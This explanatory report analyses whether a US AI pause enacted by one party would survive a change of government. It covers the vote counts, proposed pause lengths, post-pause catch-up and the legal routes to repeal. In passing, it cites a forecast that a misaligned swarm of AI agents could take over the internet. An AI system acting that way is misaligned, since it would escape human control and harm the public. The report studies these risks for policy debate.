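# Policy reversal after a change of party control, and how long an AI pause would need to last

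## The claim that a pause owned by one party would not last

In December 2026 the United States has no law that halts the development of advanced AI, but several members of the party that has just won Congress want one. Such a halt is usually called an AI pause, meaning a government order that stops companies from training or releasing AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. (Training is the long computation that produces an AI model.) A company slowing down voluntarily is not a pause in this sense, nor is a law that only requires developers to test their systems and report accidents.

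American governments often undo the work of predecessors from the other party. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Opponents of a pause, and some people who would like one, conclude that if one party enacts a pause against the wishes of the other, the pause will end when power changes hands, probably before it has done much good. Here, a policy is party-owned if one party enacts it over the opposition of most of the other and voters identify it with that party. Executive orders, which a president issues alone, and acts of Congress can both be party-owned.

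Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election of 3 November 2026, which changed who could enact a pause, though by less than the size of the victory suggests. They will have 56 of the 100 senators, their largest Senate advantage in 16 years, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026) gives them 260 of the 435 House seats after a recount in southern Minnesota, with two Louisiana districts still to vote in runoffs on 12 December. Reports from before the recount give 259.

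Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, and Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029, so the country will have divided government from January 2027. Government is unified when one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate, as Republicans have since January 2025, and divided otherwise. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer shortly before the vote that if he lost Congress "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

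The proposals for a pause come from House Democrats and from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts similar proposals. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards are in place, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has published a similar framework. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause the day after the election (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

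For now, the idea of a pause belongs to one wing of the Democratic Party, not to the party as a whole. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described the party as "split on whether to shut it all down". When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres in the spring, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced it within hours. Anton Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing, that "idiocy" was one of the words used.

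### The votes a pause law lacks

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but opponents can delay the vote indefinitely by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate normally takes 60 senators. After both chambers pass a bill, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, worked through the numbers for the new Congress. The numbers below update the House count and assume every member is present.

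| Step | Threshold | Democratic votes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 (28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs) |

The shortfalls are calculated as if every Democrat votes for the bill. That is doubtful because of Warner and Fetterman, and the sponsors need one more Republican for each Democrat who defects.

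Senate Democrats could try to abolish the filibuster. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that she doubts they will, since it would not get them past the president's veto and would let a later Republican majority legislate with 51 votes. The second drawback is serious for a pause, because the filibuster that keeps a pause from passing in 2027 would also protect an enacted one from repeal.

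Binder also observed that few senators sit near the ideological centre, so a bill that had moved far enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen. The 11 needed for an override may therefore be easier to reach than the table suggests, though with a different bill from the one Sanders wrote. Such a law could still be party-owned, because if 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives voted to override, three-quarters of the party's senators and more than four-fifths of its House members would have opposed it.

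Large cross-party majorities have formed on matters close to AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect household electricity customers from the costs of data centres, and the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. Neither regulates the training of AI models. The cross-party bill that comes nearest to a pause is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by the California Republican Jay Obernolte with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would stop one company at a time, after an official finding, and the coalition behind the bill may not hold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting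 the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

A pause before 2029 would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. In September Trump dismissed the latest safety warnings as the work of "negative forces". A one-party pause would more plausibly come from a later unified government, which Democrats could have in January 2029 at the earliest, or from a sympathetic president acting by executive order.

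### Four premises

Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) contains the clearest statement of the worry by a named person. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, and he disclosed that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, then compared two pauses that the United States might realistically get.

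One was a moratorium passed by Congress on training runs above a set amount of computation, with broad though not overwhelming public support. He thought this was probably good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chip production or better algorithms. The other was a pause by executive order, likely to be overturned the next time the party in power changed, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. He called this one "a bad thing". He held both views with low confidence. He accepted weak enforcement and unrestricted hardware progress in the moratorium he favored, so most of the difference must come from the legal form, the public support and the expectation of reversal.

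Beyond Karnofsky the argument is mostly informal. It turns up in forum threads and in conversation among people who work on AI policy, often as a general fear that AI safety will become a Democratic or a Republican cause, and nobody seems to have written it out in full. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Control of the government will pass to the other party before the pause has done its work.
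2. The new government will want to end the pause.
3. The new government will be able to end it.
4. A pause that ends early achieves too little.

Suppose Democrats win the presidency and both chambers in November 2028 and enact a pause in the middle of 2029. They could lose the House as early as the 2030 midterms, and would probably lose seats, since the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War, by KSL's count. Losing the House would not by itself end the pause, because the president could veto a repeal. A president from the other party could take office in January 2033. The pause would then have run for about three and a half years under a president who supported it, or seven and a half if that president won a second term. Whether that is too short depends on what the pause is for.

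A pause enacted by Democrats is more likely than one enacted by Republicans to be followed by a hostile government. In the database of members' stated views in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, nearly 70 percent of Republicans are generally positive about AI and fewer than 15 percent are critical, while nearly 60 percent of Democrats are critical and fewer than 15 percent are positive. Democrats would thus be less inclined to end a pause they inherited from Republicans. These party averages may be a poor guide to views on catastrophic risks, however. Before Trump's second term, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take the major catastrophic risks seriously.

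If a pause rests on an executive order, a later president who opposes it can revoke it alone. An act of Congress is harder to remove, because repeal has to pass both chambers and, outside the budget process, clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The Republicans who took office in 2025 with 53 senators would have needed seven Democrats to repeal a pause that way. The new administration could instead have stopped enforcing the law, and whether the pause survived would then have depended on whether companies kept complying.

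The premise that an early end wastes the pause has a mild form and a severe one. In the mild form, the world returns to where it was, some years later. In the severe form, it ends up worse off because of catch-up, in which developers keep collecting faster chips and better methods during the pause and then use them all at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander set out the objection for a six-month pause. He wrote that AI systems would make "one giant jump" at the end instead of improving step by step, and that small steps give engineers a chance to find faults while systems are still fairly simple. The same essay includes a related objection, that China would close some of the gap if only America stopped. Karnofsky feared much the same from an "unpause", and added the political risk that people might conclude the advocates had cried wolf.

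The conclusion depends on all four of these separate claims. Someone who gives each a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of about 0.41 (0.8 to the fourth power). At 0.9 each, it is about 0.66. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why confidence in one premise does not justify confidence in the conclusion. For instance, the long record of presidents revoking each other's orders is good evidence of what new governments want and can do, but not of whether three years of pause would have been useful. Each premise also suggests a way to strengthen a pause. A law that a successor cannot easily repeal may survive even if the successor hates it, and a pause that achieves its purpose by 2032 does not need to last any longer. A change of party is also not the only danger, since the party that enacted a pause could lose interest in it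 or yield to the companies.

### The case for taking a one-party pause anyway

People who think the danger is close can answer that a pause cannot get support from both parties. Basu wrote before the election that consensus on federal AI rules was "almost unimaginable" in 2026 and probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had just rejected an emergency moratorium. Leicht writes that the support that crosses party lines comes from the populist ends of both parties, joining Sanders with Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley, and that this pairing has had little success even on popular causes like a cap on credit-card interest. He doubts it could ever win 60 senators, because moderates who dislike being seen with either wing will find it useful to condemn a pause. Leicht concludes that nobody should want a pause. A reader who accepts his vote count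 but fears AI more than he does could conclude that the only choices are a pause owned by one party or no pause.

A party that takes up a cause also brings it staff, money and votes that a cause with mild support from both parties may never get. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-insurance law, passed the Senate in December 2009 by 60 votes to 39, with the support of the whole Democratic caucus and no Republicans, and it survived the Republicans' attempt to repeal it in 2017.

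There is some evidence against the premise that Republicans will never support a pause. In September Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him "we must slow down development". He lost to El-Sayed. In November a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members. Neither fact amounts to a vote for a pause, but they suggest that Republican opposition is less uniform than Johnson's position implies, and a party that passed a pause in 2029 might find a few Republican allies for it by 2033. Karnofsky hoped for something similar from his legislated moratorium, which he expected to start weak and to gain from the signal it sent abroad.

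The other half of the case is that a few years may be enough. Hardly anyone seems to argue this outright for a pause enacted by one party. Seth Herd comes closest in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), though he wants voters to elect a president worried about AI from either party and would rather keep the issue non-partisan. Herd thinks that much of the probability of decisive AI progress falls in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, and that a determined president could slow development in many ways without Congress. In his view, even limited slowdowns or temporary bans could ease the worst of the race. Karnofsky thought almost exactly this kind of executive action would do harm. The two disagree more about the value of a short delay than about politics.

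Herd's dates do not settle whether a pause of a few years would be enough. The danger in those years comes from what AI systems can do by then, so a pause that works would delay the danger along with the systems. A president who paused development until leaving office in January 2033 would leave the same decisions to a successor. A few years would be enough only if someone used them to finish something that outlasts the pause, such as an agreement with China or security good enough to prevent the theft of a model. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that the security work could take years, and that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs would come in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

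## How long a pause would have to last to matter

How long an AI pause would have to last depends on what its supporters want it to achieve. Some want time for safety research, and others want time to build a regulator or negotiate a treaty. Still others want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until scientists can show that it is safe. Two years might be enough for a useful research programme but far too short for prevention.

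### Proposals and their lengths

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign.

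Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying alignment on those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that today's models are far better research material, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He wants to gain that time by slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His company sells these models, which gives him a reason to prefer slowing to stopping, but his figure is still the clearest estimate from inside the industry of how much a short delay could help.

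Supporters who want time to build institutions tend to specify a date or event that would end the pause, but not how long it should last. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect household electricity bills and the climate from data centres. Those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. His later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also has an end condition and no length. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July 2026, has neither, because the signatories instead wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, so that the world would have "the option to buy time".

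In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computation used in training. He recommends that it last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the member states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

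A pause meant to prevent superintelligence would have to last longest. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with tens of thousands of others, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with the same aim. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Among other conditions for lifting it, alignment researchers would need to have spent years solving problems successfully and to have agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI designed the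 first phase of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a long slowdown that includes a shorter complete pause. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

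| Proposal | Length | What would end it | Fits in one four-year term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) | At least 6 months | Time | Yes |
| Amodei (September 2026) | "An extra year or two", by slowing down | Safety work catching up with capabilities | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | None given | None given | No length to compare |
| Senate bill S. 4214 (March 2026) | None given | New laws that expressly end it | Only if Congress passes them in time |
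| Finke (July 2026) | 5 years, perhaps 2 more | Agreement on conditions for raising the cap, or expiry | No |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | None given | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Doubtful |
| AI Futures Project (July 2026) | About 10 years | Confidence that AI systems are fully aligned | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Time, used to build international institutions | No |
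| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | "Potentially decades" | AI development no longer catastrophically dangerous | No |

Only the 2023 letter and Amodei's essay contain periods that fit within one presidential term. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two presidential elections, and a twenty-year pause five. Pauses that end on a condition instead of a date are harder to compare with presidential terms. Finke describes a trade-off between dates and expert judgement. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date has no connection with whether the danger has passed. Expert judgement follows the danger more closely but is easier to dispute. A later government that wanted to end a pause could find experts who thought the condition had been met.

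### Catch-up

How much developers catch up after a pause depends on what they can still accumulate during it. Most proposals define the pause by a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train an AI system. Such a rule forbids training runs above the limit but not preparations for them.

Chip factories would keep producing during a pause, and companies could keep buying chips to run the models they already sell. When the pause ended, they could switch those chips to training. The Senate bill is an exception because it would stop the growth of American data centres but let companies train any model in the existing ones.

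Algorithms would also keep improving, because researchers can test many ideas in runs below the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Their treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and leave runs below 10^22 unmonitored. If the thresholds stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving at that pace, after a little over four years, about one presidential term, an unmonitored run could produce a model as capable as one trained at the 10^24 limit at the start. Progress can also come in larger steps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

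Data would also accumulate during a pause, because people using existing models leave records that developers can learn from, and the models can write and check training material. Finke lists better data and better algorithms among the reasons a cap on computation would not halt AI progress.

A pause would stop large training runs, along with the lessons engineers learn only by doing them, the income from new models, and the use of each new model to help build the next.

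Suppose that without a pause, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year, and better algorithms would make each unit of computation three times as effective each year. Effective computation would then grow twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. Now suppose a two-year pause bans training runs larger than the largest one on the day it begins, and everyone obeys. Assume also that capability depends only on effective computation, and that when the pause ends, developers immediately use everything they gathered during it.

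| During the two years | Largest run possible at the end, compared with the start | Time gained by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both grow at full speed | 144 times | None |
| Chips grow at full speed, algorithms stop | 16 times | About 11 months |
| Both grow at half speed | 12 times | 12 months |
| Algorithms grow at full speed, chips stop | 9 times | About 13 months |
| Both stop | No larger | 24 months |

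If both inputs grow at a fraction f of their usual speed, a pause of length T gains (1 − f) × T of time. Preparing and finishing the first large run would take months, which adds a little to every row.

Even with full catch-up (the top row), a pause has some value, but only if the dangerous system would otherwise have arrived during it. A system due six months into a two-year pause could not appear until the pause ended, 18 months late, while one due in the third year would arrive on time.

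Which row is most realistic is debatable, because nobody has halted the largest training runs for long enough to find out. OpenAI interrupted training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks in summer 2026, which is too short to show anything about catch-up.

The long record of algorithmic progress is the best evidence that AI development would catch up substantially after a pause. A fixed end date would increase the catch-up because, as Finke points out, developers confident that nobody would renew the agreement could spend its last stretch preparing. Existing AI systems could help them, since a rule against training new models would not stop current ones from searching for better algorithms. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors.

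The same development is also a reason to doubt that catch-up would be large. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress without a pause would be faster than the twelvefold growth in the example, and a pause that stopped new generations would gain more than the table shows. Algorithms might also improve more slowly than threefold a year if researchers could not try their ideas at full scale, because that figure comes from years when they could. Companies buy expensive chips partly in the hope of income from models that a pause would forbid, so they would buy fewer if they expected a long pause, but might not if they expected the next president to end it.

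The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. Finke envisages raising the cap in gradual steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China raise a ceiling on capabilities together at the same rate. Either arrangement would spread catch-up over several years and give engineers time to look for faults between steps. A president who had campaigned against the pause would have little reason to lift it so carefully, so a reversal is likely to bring the most abrupt catch-up.

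A government could push a pause towards the bottom row by restricting more than training. Scher and colleagues would ban the research that leads towards superintelligence, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Such a pause would gain nearly as much time as it lasted, but it would need far more laws and inspectors than a compute threshold, and would give a later government more to dismantle.

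### What a lapse costs

Suppose a government drops a limit on sulphur emissions from power stations and its successor restores it four years later. People breathe dirtier air for those four years, and some fall ill. Once the limit returns, emissions fall again, and the rule provides about as much benefit each year as it did before. If it is in force for seven years out of eight, it provides roughly seven-eighths of its full benefit.

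A lapse in an AI pause would be hard to undo, because a company could use it to train a model that the pause was meant to prevent. A trained model is a file of numbers, which its owner can copy in minutes. Once the owner publishes the file, nobody can recall every copy. If the owner keeps it private, a later government could order its deletion, but would have to trust that no employee, customer or thief had kept a copy. Even if every copy were deleted, the engineers would still know how to train another model.

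Regulation also becomes harder after a pause lapses. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would need more invasive measures to control the use of AI as well as its training. A system that could do much of the work of AI research would be a particular problem, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

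If the goal is prevention, the date of the first lapse therefore matters more than the total number of years the pause is in force. A pause that holds from 2029 to 2033, lapses for a year and then returns could fail completely if a developer crosses the dangerous level in that year. Catch-up makes this more likely, because developers would start the year with everything they had gathered since 2029. Under the assumptions in the table's top row, a one-year lapse after a two-year pause would allow three years of progress.

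The difference between pollution and an AI pause is one of degree. Some pollution is permanent on any human timescale, and a species that dies out during a gap in its protection does not return. A lapse in a pause might do little lasting harm if the models trained during it still fell short of the dangerous level. A pause can also have permanent benefits. A new president can close an agency, but cannot make researchers forget a method for detecting deception in AI systems or destroy every copy of a register of where the world's chips are.

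### Whether a short pause achieves too little

The earlier example of a pause from mid-2029 to January 2033 tests the fourth premise, that a pause which ends early achieves too little. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. If it would have arrived in the middle of that year, the pause would delay it by at least two and a half years, even with full catch-up. If superintelligence were instead due in 2036, the pause would cause no delay with full catch-up and a 21-month delay with catch-up at half speed.

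Many forecasts put the critical period close to the years of such a pause. Scher and colleagues report that independent experts' median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander expects that an uncontrolled jump to superintelligence could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s. People who accept these dates have good reason to value even a short pause in 2029, but also to worry that it would start too late. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That puts the first serious danger he foresees in 2027, before either party could enact a pause over the other's opposition.

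The value of the time also depends on what researchers can do with it. Amodei's case for a year or two relies on having capable models to study. Alexander describes a stronger version, the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the two governments pause in the mid-2030s at AI systems about as able as the best human experts, lock them in secure data centres, and spend about ten years using them to solve alignment. If AI can do much of the work, each year of pause could yield more research than a year does now. Scher and colleagues doubt this, arguing that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and that systems able to solve it may already be too dangerous to use. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might still not be enough.

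Nobody can confidently pick the best moment for a pause because, as Scher and colleagues also point out, researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. A government that waited for the models most useful to study might wait too long, but stopping early to be safe would use up years of a short pause on models from which researchers would learn less.

Some of the proposed delays are so short that the dispute can hardly be about timing. In his second essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop outright, calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that this would gain 84 days in total if six generations remain before AI passes beyond human control. He thinks this contemptible.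 Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers. Over the same six generations, that would add 12 to 18 months, within the range of his "extra year or two", provided that developers made no progress while they waited.

A pause enacted by one American party would probably bind only American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven. After that, Chinese developers could pass the point where American ones had stopped. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on the chips China can buy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*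 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the American lead higher than Amodei does, doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself, and thinks the United States has ways to manage the risk. If he is right, a pause in America alone could slow AI development worldwide for longer than six months, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to follow. Otherwise, most of a pause from 2029 to 2033 would delay only American AI.

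If a foreign rival caught up during the pause, the period afterward would also be more dangerous. A developer with a long lead can spend an extra three months testing a model, but one that has just lost its lead is under pressure to skip the tests. American companies would come out of the pause under that pressure, with large stocks of unused chips. This is the strongest reason to think that a short pause could do harm, though it applies much less to a pause that China had joined.

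Another objection is that each year of pause would delay whatever medicines and other benefits better AI would bring. A pause could also be hard to manage. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the July letter, thinks deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis.

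A longer pause has dangers that a short one avoids. Alexander thinks an agreement between the United States and China would probably fall apart if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years. He also reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the rest might need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous training possible on ordinary university computers. He therefore thinks a pause should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. That is much shorter than some supporters of prevention want, but longer than one party usually holds the presidency.

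The loss from ending a pause early also depends on whether the work has value when half finished. Research mostly does, because two years of results are worth having even if the plan was for four. Prevention that ends early gains only a delay, unless people use that time to make superintelligence safer. A half-negotiated treaty is worth little. Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years, so a government that began in the middle of 2029 might have it by 2031. The organisation that Finke wants would have until the middle of 2034 to win agreement on its conditions, 18 months after a new president could take office in January 2033.

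## The legal routes by which a new government ends a policy

A president who took office in January 2033 and wanted to end an inherited pause would first need to know its legal basis. Executive orders, agency rules, acts of Congress and treaties each end by a different procedure, some of which a president can complete alone. A lawsuit can lengthen any of the times in the table.

| Route | Who has to act | Votes needed in the Senate | Usual time |
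|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | President | None | One day |
| Rewriting an agency rule | The agency | None | One to four years |
| Disapproving a rule under the Congressional Review Act | Congress and the president | Simple majority | A few months, and only for recent rules |
| Repeal by ordinary law | Congress and the president | 60 to end a filibuster | Months to years |
| Repeal through budget reconciliation | Congress and the president | Simple majority, but 60 for anything outside the budget | Three months to a year |
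| Withdrawing from a treaty | President | None, in practice | The treaty's notice period, often six months or a year |

### Executive orders

An executive order has the force of law if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), each president is generally free to amend, repeal or replace any earlier order. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021) describes the usual process, in which the president's budget office circulates a draft among the agencies concerned, the Justice Department checks that it is lawful, and the president signs it. Few enforceable rules govern the drafting, and presidents have sometimes skipped these steps without legal consequence. An incoming president's staff can write a revocation before the inauguration, so that the old policy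 ends on the first day.

Between 1992 and 2009, presidents repeatedly reversed one another's policies on workplace notices. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within six weeks of the new president's inauguration, but Clinton's and George W. Bush's policies each lasted about eight years because both men won second terms. Donald Trump left Obama's order in place in 2017, so a change of party did not always bring a reversal.

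A pause by executive order could also fail before any change of party. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. A president who ordered companies to stop training AI models would need an existing statute that allowed it, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would ask a court to read that statute narrowly. If the order survived, Congress could write it into law, and a later president could not then revoke it by executive order.

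### Agency rules

Most detailed federal regulation takes the form of rules, which agencies write under powers that Congress gives them. To rescind or replace a rule, an agency normally has to repeat the procedure it used to make the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal and invites public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a final version, with its reasons and answers to significant comments, and normally waits at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the 16 rules it reviewed had taken about four years on average. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14.

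Opponents can then sue, and the agency has to defend its reasons. In 1977 Jimmy Carter's Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981, arguing that most carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that drops a rule has to examine the evidence and explain its choice, much as it does when it adopts one. The department issued a new requirement in 1984.

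In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had begun to treat single swear words as violations after years of tolerating them, and the Court upheld the change by five votes to four. The majority held that an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one. It must acknowledge that it is changing course, stay within the statute and give good reasons. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have made serious commitments based on the old one.

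An AI agency could slow a successor down by basing a pause on factual findings. Suppose it justified the pause with tests in which models above a certain size broke into well-defended computer networks. New officials who lifted the pause because they thought such models harmless would have to explain what was wrong with the tests. But they could instead accept the tests and argue that competition with China mattered more, which would contradict no finding. Most judges would probably uphold a reversal that was well argued on those grounds.

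Agencies may skip the comment period if they have good cause, but courts have usually read this exception narrowly. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to rely on it when repealing rules they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions.

Congress can also overturn a rule that an agency recently finished. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, because the Act limits Senate debate to ten hours, which prevents a filibuster. The president then has to sign it. Congress has about 60 days of session to act, which can span several calendar months. If the session ends before that period is over, the next Congress gets a new one. A new government can therefore overturn rules that its predecessor finished after about August of the election year. The agency may not reissue an overturned rule in substantially the same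 form unless a new law allows it. Congress used the Act once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and 2018, and more than a dozen times in 2025.

If a pause were enacted in 2029, Congress could not use the Congressional Review Act in 2033 against a rule from 2030, but it could use it against one from October 2032, such as an order that lowered the compute threshold in the last months of the old administration.

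### Acts of Congress

Congress repeals a law by passing another one, which faces the same filibuster and possible veto as the original. Supporters of a pause could not prevent repeal by forbidding it in their law. Each Congress has the same power to legislate as the one before, so an ordinary majority vote could repeal the law even if it contained a clause requiring a two-thirds vote. Chief Justice John Marshall stated this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, with an exception for property rights that an earlier law had granted.

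Under Sanders's data-centre bill in the U.S. Senate, only a law that expressly ends the moratorium could end it. If a later Congress passed a vague AI law, this requirement would help judges decide whether that law had implicitly ended the moratorium. A later Congress could still end the moratorium in one plain sentence.

The filibuster is the main obstacle to repeal, and it rests only on the Senate's own rules and practice, which a majority can change. Democrats ended it for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. If Democrats held 52 Senate seats in 2029 and ended it for legislation, they could pass a pause with 51 votes, but Republicans could then repeal it in 2033 with 51 votes instead of 60. Ending the filibuster only for AI bills would not protect the pause, because the exception would also cover a repeal.

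This symmetry weakens the case for a one-party pause less than it seems to. A party with 52 senators and no allies on the other side cannot pass a pause while the filibuster stands, so abolishing the filibuster leaves the pause no worse off. But abolition would expose the other laws that the party wants to protect from a bare majority, and senators who favour a pause might refuse for that reason. The filibuster might also fail to protect a pause that did pass with 60 votes, because a hostile majority could abolish it too. Trump urged Republican senators to do so in autumn 2025, but their leader, John Thune, refused.

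Congress can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, a procedure for laws about taxes and spending. Both chambers first agree on a budget resolution, which instructs committees to change spending or revenue by stated amounts. The committees write the bill, the House passes it, and the Senate can debate it for only 20 hours before a majority vote. In 2025 Trump signed such a bill less than three months after Congress agreed on the budget resolution.

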